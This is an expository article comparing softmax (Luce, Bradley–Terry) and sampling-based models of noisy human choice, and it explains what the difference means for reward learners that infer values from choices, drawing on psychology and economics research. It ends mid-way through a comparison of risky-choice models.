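# How choice noise from mental sampling differs from softmax noise, and what that does to reward learning

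## Two models of a person who chooses inconsistently

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Economists and psychologists describe this with models of stochastic choice, which give every option a probability instead of predicting a single choice. Such a model combines what each option is worth to the person with noise that sometimes leads the person to take a worse one. The noise matters for predicting behaviour, and even more for inferring values from choices, because a mistake and a preference can look the same to an observer.

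One widely used model of inconsistent choice is softmax, in which the probability of choosing an option depends only on its utility and the utilities of the other options. Another is sampling-based choice, in which the person recalls or imagines a few possible outcomes of each option and picks the option whose sampled outcomes look best.

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) gives an example that suits both models. A newcomer to a town has to choose a road to work. She tries each road once or several times and keeps the one that did best on average. She can choose wrongly, because she may have tried the better road on the day of a baseball game. Now suppose she chooses again every morning between a valley road and a hill road, and that ten minutes of travel time are worth one unit of utility to her. The valley road is ten minutes faster on average, so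 the utility gap, Δ, is 1. But traffic varies, and on some mornings she takes the hill road.

### Softmax choice

Softmax gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(β uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the choice settles on the best one; *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this smooth passage from random to optimal choice among the rule's attractions. The names Boltzmann choice and logit choice refer to the same formula.

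For two roads the formula shrinks to

P(valley) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and the logarithm of the odds in favour of the valley road is simply βΔ. Statisticians know this two-option form as the Bradley–Terry model. They usually write it with a positive weight πᵢ for each option, which here equals exp(β uᵢ), so that option i beats option j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. Researchers have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and the development of large language models.

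The many-option formula goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom about how choices from a small menu relate to choices from a larger one. Let T be the full menu and S a part of it that contains option i. Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σⱼ P(j from T), with the sum over the options j in S.

Under the axiom, removing options from the menu raises the probabilities of those that remain but keeps their ratios the same. If we take each option's probability on the full menu as its weight πᵢ, the axiom gives P(i) = πᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼ for every menu. It doesn't specify how weight relates to utility. If we also assume that πᵢ = exp(β uᵢ), the formula becomes softmax.

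The axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. This causes problems when some options resemble each other. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020), which traces the rule from Luce to robotics, gives the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the left path's probability to 0.25, though the left path itself has not changed.

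Softmax also has a reading as a process in the head. Suppose the commuter perceives each road's utility with an error, so that she values road i at uᵢ + εᵢ, and then takes the road that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−βx)),

her choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. The reason is a convenient property of this curve. Her valuation of road i falls below x with probability exp(−πᵢ e^(−βx)), and both valuations fall below x with probability exp(−(π₁ + π₂) e^(−βx)). The weights add up in the exponent, and that sum is the denominator of the choice formula.

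Choices between pairs give little reason to take the Gumbel curve seriously. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that for pairs the predictions of Luce's axiom are almost identical to those of a model with normally distributed errors, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. He also proves that other, rather odd error distributions reproduce the axiom exactly for pairs. The Gumbel distribution is the only one that reproduces the axiom once the data include choices among three options, provided that the errors are independent and identically distributed.

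The error has the same distribution for a road that takes thirty minutes every day as for one that takes fifteen minutes on a good day and an hour on a bad one. If the commuter dislikes unpredictable journeys, a softmax model can lower the unpredictable road's utility, but it cannot represent that road as harder to judge. Current work on learning preferences still uses the rule in this form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, models a person who is still finding out what is rewarding as choosing by softmax over her current estimates, and treats the softmax part as an inability to optimise rather than a description of how she learns.

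### Choosing from a sample

In the sampling model, the commuter recalls k days before setting out, where k is the sample size. For each day she works out how much better the valley road was than the hill road. She then averages the k differences and takes the valley road if the average is above zero. Osborne and Rubinstein say a person may sample "literally or virtually", by trying the options out or by thinking them through.

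Let σ, the spread, be the standard deviation of the payoff difference from one sampled day to the next. The average of k independent differences then has mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√k. If that average is roughly normal, the commuter takes the better road with probability

P(valley) = Φ(√k Δ / σ)

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal curve. The formula is exact when the daily differences are themselves normal. Otherwise it relies on the tendency of averages to become normal as k grows, and with a handful of samples and a lopsided payoff it can be well off.

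σ depends on how she samples. If she compares the two roads on the same remembered days, the effect of rain that slows both cancels out, and σ is smaller. If she recalls different days for each road, σ² is the sum of the two roads' variances. *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2025) uses separate draws as its benchmark, with n draws split equally between the options and a standard deviation of 1 for each draw. Its choice probability, Φ(Δ√n/2), is the formula above with k = n/2 and σ = √2.

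Drawing the same number of memories for each option is also an assumption. A person who mostly drives through the valley will have more memories of the valley road, and Danenberg and Spiegler analyze the case where memories are proportional to past choices. With a gap of one standard deviation between the options and 30 memories in total, the person chooses the better option about 99.7% of the time if the memories are split equally, but only about 92.5% of the time if the split is proportional, because having few memories of the worse option makes it easier to overrate.

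In all these versions, the person makes no allowance for the sample being small. Like softmax, the model adds noise to utility, but the noise now comes from sampling. Its standard deviation is σ/√k, which depends on the options through σ and on the person's effort through k. Hamilton and colleagues describe an older result by Thompson and Singh that illustrates the difference between the two kinds of noise. The errors in a sensation tend towards a normal distribution if the sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and, for many common kinds of stimulus, towards a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them.

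Busemeyer (1985), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of model in an experiment. His subjects chose between a sure payoff of −3, 0 or +3 cents and a gamble that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of either 5 or 50 cents. If utility is linear in money and a subject recalls four past outcomes, the sampling formula predicts that the subject will correctly take a sure +3 cents 88% of the time against the low-variance gamble but only 55% of the time against the high-variance one. When the sure payoff is −3 cents, the gamble is the correct choice, and the formula predicts that the subject will take it 88% of the time if its variance is low and 55% if it is high. Greater variance therefore makes the gamble more popular against the +3 payoff and less popular against the −3 payoff. Softmax cannot produce this reversal with a fixed utility for each gamble, because the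 gamble with the higher utility would be chosen more often against every sure payoff. The reversal appeared in all six subjects, but the sampling model's prediction that more time would make choices more accurate failed for the high-variance gamble.

### One choice that fits both models

Suppose the difference in travel time between the commuter's two roads has a standard deviation of twenty minutes, so that σ = 2, and that she recalls four days. Then √k Δ / σ = 2 × 1 / 2 = 1, and since Φ(1) is 0.84, she takes the valley road on 84% of mornings. If she recalled only one day, she would take it on 69% of mornings, and if she recalled sixteen, on 98%.

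Softmax can match the 84% exactly. Since Δ = 1, the β it needs equals the log-odds of that probability, ln(0.841/0.159), or about 1.67. The two models also have similar amounts of noise. The averaged difference in the sampling model has a standard deviation of 1.00, and the difference between two Gumbel errors at this β has a standard deviation of about 1.09.

The match is no evidence for either model, because softmax has one free parameter, β, and some value of β will reproduce any single choice frequency between 50% and 100%. To tell the models apart, one has to fit β to one choice, change something about the options, and check whether the same β still fits. Under some conditions it does, and sampling and softmax coincide exactly, but the formulas alone do not guarantee this.

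### What a reward learner does with the choices

A reward learner is a system that infers what a person values from that person's choices. It needs an assumed model of how values produce choices, which it then runs in reverse. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, lay out the procedure for robots, with softmax as the assumed model. The learner considers a candidate reward function r, which assigns a number to each possible behaviour, and computes how probable the person's actual choice c would be if r were correct. That probability is the likelihood. Bayes' rule then combines it with the learner's prior belief:

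P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

In practice, many systems skip the prior and look for the reward function, often a neural network, that makes the observed choices most probable. These choices can be implicit. For example, Jeon and colleagues treat a person switching a robot off as a choice between a course of events in which the robot stops and one in which it carries on.

For the two roads the calculation is short. Suppose the learner sees 100 mornings, 84 of them on the valley road, and treats each morning as independent of the rest once the utilities are given. The likelihood is then

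[1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))]⁸⁴ × [1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))]¹⁶

and it is largest where βΔ = ln(84/16), about 1.66. The data determine only this product. A learner that sets β to 1 will report a gap of 1.66 units, and one that sets it to 1.67 will report a gap of 1. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, states the general fact: multiplying all utilities by a constant has the same effect on choices as multiplying the coefficient by it.

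For many purposes this does no harm, because relative sizes are enough. Suppose the commuter also prefers the hill road to a third, coastal road on 69 mornings out of 100. The learner computes ln(69/31), about 0.80, and concludes that the second gap is roughly half the first. It can add the two figures and predict that she would choose the valley road over the coast road about 92% of the time, without having seen her make that choice. But comparing the gaps this way assumes that the same β applies to both pairs. If she samples, the second figure could be lower because the coast road is less predictable, rather than because the gap is smaller.

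In that case the learner's model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters makes it true. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if softmax cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, a learner that relies on it cannot recover the correct reward from their behaviour. That is too strong if the learner only needs to know which of two roads is better, since both formulas predict that the better road is chosen more often. But the warning is fair for estimates of how much better one road is, and it applies wherever a change in the options makes the two models' predictions diverge. Five such changes follow, illustrated with the commuter's numbers.

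- Doubling every payoff doubles Δ and σ together, so a person who samples still takes the better road 84% of the time, while softmax with β held at 1.67 puts the figure at 97%.
- A disaster that strikes on one day in a hundred is absent from 96% of four-day samples, whereas under softmax it lowers the road's expected utility, and with it the road's chances, on every occasion.
- If the valley road's average lead grows to thirty minutes and σ stays the same, softmax has the commuter making a mistake on 0.7% of mornings and the normal sampling formula on 0.13%, and the ratio between the two widens as the lead grows.
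- Near copies of a road each take a full share under softmax, but a person who judges all the roads on the same few remembered days finds that the copies do well or badly together, so that they divide roughly one share among them.
- Softmax, as reward learners normally apply it, draws fresh noise for every choice, while a commuter who goes back to the same four memories each morning repeats the same mistake each morning, and a hundred of her choices may then carry little more information than one.

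## The case that softmax describes sampling well enough

A defender of softmax can accept that people choose by sampling, because when a person draws very few samples, softmax can be shown mathematically to describe their choices exactly, or so nearly that ordinary data would not show the difference. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, supply most of the argument, although they wanted to explain why people's judgments agree with ideal statistical reasoning on average while single judgments look like guesses. In one experiment they discuss, people estimated a cake's total baking time after learning that it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The answers varied about as much as real baking times do. People who combined everything they knew into a best estimate would have given answers close to one figure, so Vul and colleagues infer that each person thought of one or a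 few baking times and answered from those. They admit that the answers could also have varied because people had known different cakes.

### One sample gives Luce's rule

Vul and colleagues assume that in a choice between two options, exactly one is right each time, and that being right always earns the same reward. Let p be the probability, given what the person knows, that option A is right. For the commuter, p is the share of days on which the valley road is faster. If the daily differences are normally distributed with Δ = 1 and σ = 2, p is 0.69.

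If she recalls a single day and takes whichever road was faster that day, she takes the valley road with probability p. Psychologists call this probability matching. In experiments where people repeatedly guess which of two levers will pay out, they pull each lever about as often as it pays, although they would earn more by always pulling the better one.

Probability matching is Luce's rule with p and 1 − p as the weights. It belongs to a family of rules with an exponent L:

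P(A) = p^L / (p^L + (1 − p)^L)

At L = 1, the person chooses each option with the probability that it is right, and as L grows, she increasingly chooses the option that is more likely to be right. Since p^L equals exp(L ln p), this rule is softmax with ln p as the utility and L as β. An observer who knows p can calculate L from the choices by dividing the log-odds of choosing A by the log-odds of A being right. Vul and colleagues use L as a proxy for the number of samples and find that it is higher in experiments with more money at stake.

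A single sample can even produce softmax in utility itself. Suppose the daily difference between the roads follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, with mean Δ and scale s. The chance that the valley road was faster on a random day is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/s))

which is the softmax formula with β = 1/s. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has this same logistic distribution. So one remembered day of traffic can do all the work that the Gumbel errors do in the usual derivation.

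### Sampling until one option leads

People may recall more than one day. Vul and colleagues consider a person who keeps sampling until one option has won T more samples than the other, then chooses that option. This is a sequential probability ratio test, which needs fewer samples on average than any other rule to reach a given level of confidence.

Its choice probabilities follow from a short argument. Take any sequence of samples that ends with option A ahead by T. If B won m of those samples, A won m + T, and the sequence has probability

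p^(m+T) (1 − p)^m

Now swap the winner of every sample. The swapped sequence ends with B ahead by T, and it has probability p^m (1 − p)^(m+T). The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^T times the second, whatever m is. Every sequence that ends in A has exactly one such partner that ends in B, so the same ratio holds between the total probabilities of the two choices. The person is certain to stop eventually, which means that the two totals add up to 1, and therefore

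P(A) = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T)

This is the family above with L = T. It matches softmax in ln p exactly for every p and T. If the daily differences are logistic, it also matches exactly in utility, with β = T/s, so the rationality coefficient measures the lead a person requires before she decides.

Suppose a commuter recalls past days until one road has been faster on two more of them than the other. She recalls about 3.5 days on average before deciding, and she takes the valley road on 83% of mornings. The commuter who averages the time differences over four days takes it on 84%.

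### Taking the majority of a fixed sample

A person might instead decide in advance to recall k days and take the road that was faster on most of them. For k = 3, the valley road wins if it was faster on all three days, which has probability p³, or on exactly two, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is

P(A) = p²(3 − 2p)

No single exponent reproduces the majority-rule curve exactly, but a softmax curve with L fixed at 1.55 stays within half a percentage point of it at every value of p. The commuter chooses A 78.4% of the time at p = 0.7, which implies L = 1.52, and 97.2% of the time at p = 0.9, which implies L = 1.61. The implied exponent rises from 1.5 when p is near one half to 2 as p approaches 1, and most of that rise occurs where she hardly ever chooses B. At p = 0.7, an experimenter would need around 40,000 choices for the gap between the curves to reach two standard errors.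 Even near p = 0.96, where mistakes are rare and the gap is easiest to detect, it would take roughly 3,000.

For k = 5 the exponent drifts further, from about 1.9 at p = 0.7 to 2.2 at p = 0.9, but a constant exponent still fits to within one percentage point. At k = 1 the majority rule, the lead rule and probability matching are the same. Softmax therefore describes sampling better when people draw fewer samples, so it matters whether there is reason to expect them to draw so few.

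### Why one sample may be enough

Time spent thinking about one choice leaves less time for later ones. To account for this, Vul and colleagues use the ratio of the time an action takes to the time one sample takes. When the ratio is 10, taking ten samples doubles the time spent on a choice. They assume that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and look for the number of samples that maximizes reward per unit of time.

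A person who guesses without sampling is right half the time. With one sample, she is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages two thirds over all values of p. If she knew p exactly, she would be right three quarters of the time on average. One sample therefore gives her two thirds of the improvement that perfect knowledge would, and further samples add little. The table gives the ratios at which each sample size is best under the same assumptions. It omits even sample sizes because ties keep them from doing better than the odd size just below.

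| Samples (k) | Average share of right choices | Best ratios if a mistake costs nothing | Best ratios if a mistake costs what a right choice earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 3 | none |
| 1 | 66.7% | 3 to 39 | below 9 |
| 3 | 70% | 39 to 95 | 9 to 25 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 95 to 175 | 25 to 49 |

At a ratio of c, taking k samples multiplies the time per choice by 1 + k/c. When mistakes carry no penalty, one sample beats none if (2/3) / (1 + 1/c) is above 1/2, which requires c to be above 3. Vul and colleagues put this threshold at 2, and say that when mistakes are punished, one sample stops being best above a ratio of 10. Their assumption of a uniform p gives 3 and 9 instead, but their conclusion still holds. It also changes little if the person can stop sampling as soon as one option leads by enough. Vul and colleagues find that when mistakes carry no penalty, the best stopping rule takes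 at most about one sample on average at ratios below 25.

We can only guess which ratio applies to real decisions. Vul and colleagues suggest about 10 for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. At a ratio of 10, one sample is best if mistakes go unpunished. If mistakes are punished, three samples earn less than 2% more than one. The best number of samples also depends on what is assumed about p. If most of a person's choices have p near 0.7, more samples are worth taking, because such choices are neither obvious nor hopeless. When sampling is very fast relative to acting and there are 32 options, the best number can reach 75, though one sample remains best over a wide range of ratios.

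Calculating the best policy cannot show that people follow it. Vul and colleagues limit their claim to judgments about what is likely to be true, such as which of two categories an object belongs to. People seem to use far more of what they know when they aim a movement or give a graded answer, such as how similar two things are.

### Two derivations that need no sampling

Economists have derived softmax in a different way. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who does not know the options' payoffs but can investigate them at a cost before choosing. She chooses what to find out and how precisely. The cost is λ times the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log M when M possibilities are equally likely. This is equivalent to a fixed cost per yes-or-no question, since the expected number of questions she needs is proportional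 to the fall in entropy.

Let Pᵢ(v) be the probability that she chooses option i when the true payoffs are v, and let Pᵢ⁰ be its average over all the payoffs she thinks possible. If she makes option i slightly more likely in state v, she gains its payoff vᵢ and pays an extra information cost of λ(ln Pᵢ(v) − ln Pᵢ⁰). At the optimum, the gain minus the cost must be the same for every option she might choose, because otherwise she could do better by shifting probability from one to another. Solving for Pᵢ(v) gives

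Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ)

If the options look alike before she investigates, the Pᵢ⁰ are all equal and cancel, leaving softmax with β = 1/λ. Otherwise her choices favour options that looked good beforehand, and plain softmax doesn't describe them.

This derivation does not need the Gumbel curve, which Matějka and McKay see as lacking a clear economic or psychological justification. It also gives a reason for β to stay constant where the sampling model predicts a change. As long as the options look alike beforehand, the formula does not depend on how uncertain the person was initially, because someone who is more uncertain gathers more information. But a commuter who can only recall random days makes larger errors as σ grows, unless she recalls more days.

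The result depends on the entropy cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a given set of prior beliefs, the same kind of reasoning with other information costs can lead to any model that adds random errors to utility. An economist who prefers normal errors could therefore find an information cost that justifies them. The argument from yes-or-no questions supports the entropy cost, but whether that cost describes human attention is an empirical question.

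A further derivation starts from the brain. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, build on the drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of noisy evidence moves up or down until it hits a threshold. The total drifts at a rate equal to the difference in value between two options, v(a) − v(b), and random noise of fixed size pushes it about. If it starts at zero and the thresholds are at +β and −β, the probability of choosing a is exactly

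1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(a) − v(b))))

The process is a continuous version of sampling until one option leads, but the evidence reflects how much better an option is, so the formula contains values rather than ln p.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend this to longer menus by describing a person who holds one option in mind, compares it with another by drift-diffusion and keeps the winner, repeating this until time runs out. Suppose she is as likely to consider b while holding a as to consider a while holding b. A comparison favours a over b by odds of exp(β(v(a) − v(b))), and in the long run she must switch equally often in both directions. The share of time she spends holding each option is therefore proportional to exp(βv), which is softmax over the whole menu.

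The model's choices approach softmax in the long run, and in simulations a few seconds was long enough. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues simulated choices among eight snacks, using thresholds that other researchers had estimated from people choosing between two. With deadlines of 4 and 12 seconds, 10,000 simulated choices in each condition matched softmax almost perfectly. Even if every comparison took the longest average time the model allows, about eleven would fit into either deadline. The simulations show that the mechanism is fast enough to work, but not that people use it, since nobody compared the results with human choices from eight snacks.

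According to the same work, softmax can describe choices made under several deadlines only if they satisfy Luce's axiom at each deadline and a longer deadline leaves the order of preference strengths unchanged. The strength of a preference is how far deliberation has moved the log-odds from their starting point. No setting of the model's parameters fits a person whose preference for tea over coffee is stronger than her preference for cake over fruit after two seconds, but weaker after ten.

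### How little a choice between two options reveals

Yellott observed that choices between pairs barely distinguish normal errors from Gumbel ones. In the commuter's case, softmax with β set to 1.70 √k/σ stays within one percentage point of the sampling formula, Φ(√k Δ/σ), at every Δ. Separating the two curves by two standard errors would take more than 9,000 choices if she takes the better road about 70% of the time, and roughly 1,000 if she takes it 98% of the time. Either number is a lot for one person choosing between the same two roads, since she might well get tired or change her mind before the end.

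This supports the case for softmax, because a reward learner trained on paired comparisons loses almost no predictive accuracy by assuming logistic noise when the true noise is normal, at least until mistakes become very rare. But the comparison holds σ and k fixed, so it shows that the shape of the noise is hard to detect and doesn't test whether the amount of noise varies between pairs of options.

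### The exponent acts on the probability of being best

The exact results for counted wins apply to a softmax over ln p, while a reward learner normally uses a softmax over utility. The two can be close. If the difference between two roads is normally distributed with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, the log-odds that one road is faster are about 1.6 Δ/σ, as long as Δ is no larger than σ. When σ is the same for every pair of options, a learner that fits softmax to utilities will recover the relative sizes of the utility gaps quite well.

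Busemeyer's gambles violated that condition. Higher variance brings the probability p that the better option wins on a given draw closer to one half, so softmax in ln p reproduces the reversal he found. The rule still has the right form in such cases, but the learner has to know p, which is a property of the pair of options.

The problem is worse when payoffs are lopsided. Suppose the valley road is ten minutes faster than the hill road on 95 days in 100 and five hours slower on the other five. In the commuter's units, its average advantage is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, so the hill road is better. But p is 0.95, so she takes the valley road 95% of the time if she recalls one day and 99.7% of the time if she waits for a lead of two days. She would choose the same way if the valley road were only ten minutes slower on its bad days, although its average advantage would then be +0.9. Under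 softmax applied to utility, with β at 1.67, she would take the valley road 29% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second.

Vul and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of Russian roulette, where a player who imagines one outcome will probably not imagine the loaded chamber. The problem arises because the decision-maker in their model counts wins and ignores their size, which is harmless only when every right choice earns the same reward. The diffusion model avoids it by assuming that evidence drifts in proportion to the difference in value. For someone who counts wins, more thought makes the mistake more common. Increasing T makes the commuter more likely to take the valley road, whereas increasing β in a softmax over utility would make her more likely to take the hill road.

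## The case that choice noise comes from sampling in the mind

Softmax can fit the choices of a person who samples, even though it doesn't describe how she makes them. To find out whether people do sample, psychologists have tried to locate where randomness enters a decision. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three points. Sensory noise enters first, when a person misperceives what is in front of her. Computational noise enters while she works out what the options are worth. Response noise enters last, when she presses the wrong key or when an error distorts each option's finished value just before she compares the values. Sanborn and colleagues argue that much of the variability in behaviour is computational, and that the mind produces it by reasoning from samples.

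Softmax, as reward learners use it, is a model of response noise, while the sampling model is one of computational noise.

### Random errors in combining evidence

The most direct evidence for computational noise comes from a perceptual task that Drugowitsch and colleagues ran in 2016. Participants saw a series of striped patches whose tilts gave probabilistic clues to which of several categories was correct. The experimenters varied the numbers of patches and categories. As Sanborn and colleagues describe the analysis, an error in seeing a tilt affects the evidence for every category, while a computational error affects each category separately and occurs again after every patch. Response noise occurs only once, at the end. If each patch adds an independent error with variance v and the response adds one with variance r, the total variance after n patches is nv + r, so varying n helps separate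 the noise added by each patch from response noise. Computational noise explained almost all of the gap between the participants' performance and an ideal reasoner's.

That gap could be partly systematic. Someone who always gives the first patch too much weight will make the same mistake every time she sees the same series. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore showed participants identical trials more than once. Systematic errors recur on such trials, which allowed the researchers to separate them from random ones, and they attributed two thirds of the noise to randomness in inference. In 2019, Stengård and van den Berg found computational errors of similar size in visual search, though sensory noise mattered more when viewing time was short.

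These tasks have right answers, so they do not show that preferences vary for the same reason. Inference can also be random without sampling. Drugowitsch and colleagues modelled random inference by adding a normally distributed error at each step. In one model comparison that Sanborn and colleagues review, simple sampling ranked only third.

### Repeated choices and dominated gambles

Most of the evidence on preferences comes from asking people to choose twice between the same two gambles. The payoffs and probabilities are printed as numbers, so there is almost nothing to misperceive. When the gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their choice on about 25% of repeats, a figure Sanborn and colleagues take from a 2006 literature review by Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers. Some reversals reflect a steady drift towards safer gambles, but after allowing for this drift, people are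 still inconsistent on more than 14% of repeats. For the second figure, Sanborn and colleagues cite a 2009 book by Bardsley and colleagues and *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002).

Changes in context do not seem to explain the rest. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people make the same choices four times, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a different one. Two answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time, and keeping the order the same made no difference. Participants grew more consistent with practice and relied more on simple rules, but their choices came no closer to maximizing expected value or expected utility. A reward learner could easily infer a rising β from this growing consistency, which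 would be wrong.

A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a person who is indifferent between two gambles loses nothing by switching. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) ask whether repeated choices fit utility theory once the theory allows for indifference.

People are far more consistent when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. Sanborn and colleagues give this example:

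- Gamble A pays £30 with probability 15% and £10 with probability 10%.
- Gamble B pays £30 with probability 10% and £10 with probability 15%.

When one option dominated the other, *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) reported an inconsistency rate of 2.39%, and Spicer and colleagues reported 5.48%. In their first experiment, Spicer and colleagues used the dominated pairs as attention checks and dropped 11 of 166 participants for failing them. If the 5.48% excludes such people, it understates how often people in general make such errors.

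The contrast between 25% and these low figures does not by itself refute softmax. If a person picks her less favoured option with probability q, independently each time, she reverses her choice on 2q(1 − q) of repeats. A reversal rate of 25% therefore implies a q of about 15%, while rates of 2.39% and 5.48% imply 1.2% and 2.8%. Under softmax, the dominated pairs would need utility gaps only 2 to 2.5 times as large as the others to produce this difference. Gaps that much larger are quite possible, because the 25% comes from gambles chosen for their similar expected values.

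A softmax over expected value predicts the same error rate for every pair of options with the same gap in expected value. Gamble A is worth £5.50 on average and gamble B £4.50, so replacing B with a sure £4.50 leaves the gap at £1 and the predicted error rate unchanged. But A dominates B and is plainly better, whereas a cautious person could reasonably hesitate between A and the sure money. The two values alone don't show whether one option dominates the other, so an error added after the valuation cannot depend on dominance. Loomes and Sugden tested a model that adds a random error to the difference in value, and it predicted more violations of dominance than their participants committed.

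### Preferences that change, and dominance that people notice

One way to explain the contrast needs no sampling of outcomes. In random-preference models, a person has a slightly different utility function each time she chooses. For any utility function u, the advantage of A over B is

0.05 × (u(£30) − u(£10))

which is positive whenever more money is better. Changes in her attitude to risk alter its size but never its sign. Against a sure £4.50 they can change the sign too. If u(x) = x^α, she prefers gamble A when α is above about 0.88 and the sure money when it is below. A person whose α moves around that value will be inconsistent in the second choice and perfectly consistent in the first.

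People sometimes take a dominated gamble, so predicting perfect consistency is slightly too strong. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden compared several models on two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 choices. The best model combined random preferences with a tremble, a small chance of choosing at random. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, also conclude that both kinds of noise are needed, and they show how the combination can mislead an observer. In their example, α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so a person prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $10 on 60% of occasions. Once they add softmax noise, she chooses the gamble 53% of the time. Her utility differences are larger when α is high, so noise overturns her preference for the gamble less often than her preference for the sure $5.

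Sanborn and colleagues count random preferences as computational noise. But a reward learner should treat them differently from sampling error, because a person whose preferences vary randomly still chooses what she wants at that moment, so the learner has no mistake to correct.

A further possibility is that people first check whether one gamble dominates the other, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979, and only evaluate the gambles if neither does. This would explain why dominance matters less when it is hard to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered these two gambles:

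- One pays $99 with probability 92%, $91 with probability 3% and $6 with probability 5%.
- The other pays $99 with probability 95%, $8 with probability 3% and $6 with probability 2%.

The second gamble dominates the first, but most people chose the first. Neither random preferences within expected utility theory nor a softmax over expected utility can produce a majority for a dominated gamble. Dominance detection explains why people don't rule out the worse gamble here as they usually would, but another theory is needed to explain why that gamble looks attractive.

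### Independent draws

The simplest sampler is the commuter's average of k remembered outcomes. If a person draws separately for each option, this model handles dominance much worse than softmax. Suppose she imagines playing gambles A and B once each. A does better 21% of the time, B does better 19.75% of the time, and otherwise they tie. The difference between two separate draws has a standard deviation of about £14, while the gap is only £1. By the normal approximation, she would need about 1,000 draws from each gamble to reduce her reversals to 2.39%.

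A sampling model avoids this problem if the person imagines the same event for both options. For example, one draw from 100 numbered tickets could settle both gambles, with the best prizes on the lowest numbers. Tickets 1 to 10 pay £30 in both gambles. Tickets 11 to 15 pay £30 in gamble A and £10 in gamble B, and the remaining tickets pay the same in both. No ticket favours B, so a person who compares the gambles ticket by ticket never prefers it, however few tickets she draws. The evidence on dominance therefore supports sampling only if the two options share their samples.

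### Decision field theory

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, makes such comparisons one after another. The person starts with a preference of zero and attends to one possible event. She compares the two payoffs in that event and adds the difference to her running preference. Then her attention moves to another event, and she continues until the total reaches a threshold θ in favour of one option or the other. After t steps, with s the event she is attending to,

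preference(t) = preference(t − 1) + u(A in s) − u(B in s)

If each step is small compared with the threshold, she chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2θΔ/σ²))

which has the form of softmax with β = 2θ/σ². The diffusion model in the previous section had noise of a fixed size, and so a fixed β. Here the noise comes from the payoffs themselves, and doubling σ divides β by four unless the person also raises her threshold.

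In 2014 Sudeep Bhatia extended the theory by letting attention stray, so that the person sometimes considers an outcome regardless of its probability. In *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) compared this version with cumulative prospect theory and Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange model (TAX). Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular model of risky choice, values each gamble by transforming both payoffs and probabilities, then usually applies a softmax rule. TAX weights a gamble's outcomes by the attention they receive.

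They tested the models on choice paradoxes, which are patterns of choice that a theory rules out for all values of its parameters. The table gives three of the choices. The observed shares come from earlier experiments by Birnbaum and Navarrete, and the predictions use parameters that Kellen and colleagues estimated from a separate study.

| First gamble against second gamble | Observed share taking the first | TAX | Extended decision field theory |
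|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (85%), $50 (15%) against $100 (95%), $7 (5%) | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| $100 (85%), $50 (10%), $50 (5%) against $100 (85%), $100 (10%), $7 (5%) | 38% | 44% | 49% |
| $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) against $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) | 27% | 46% | 37% |

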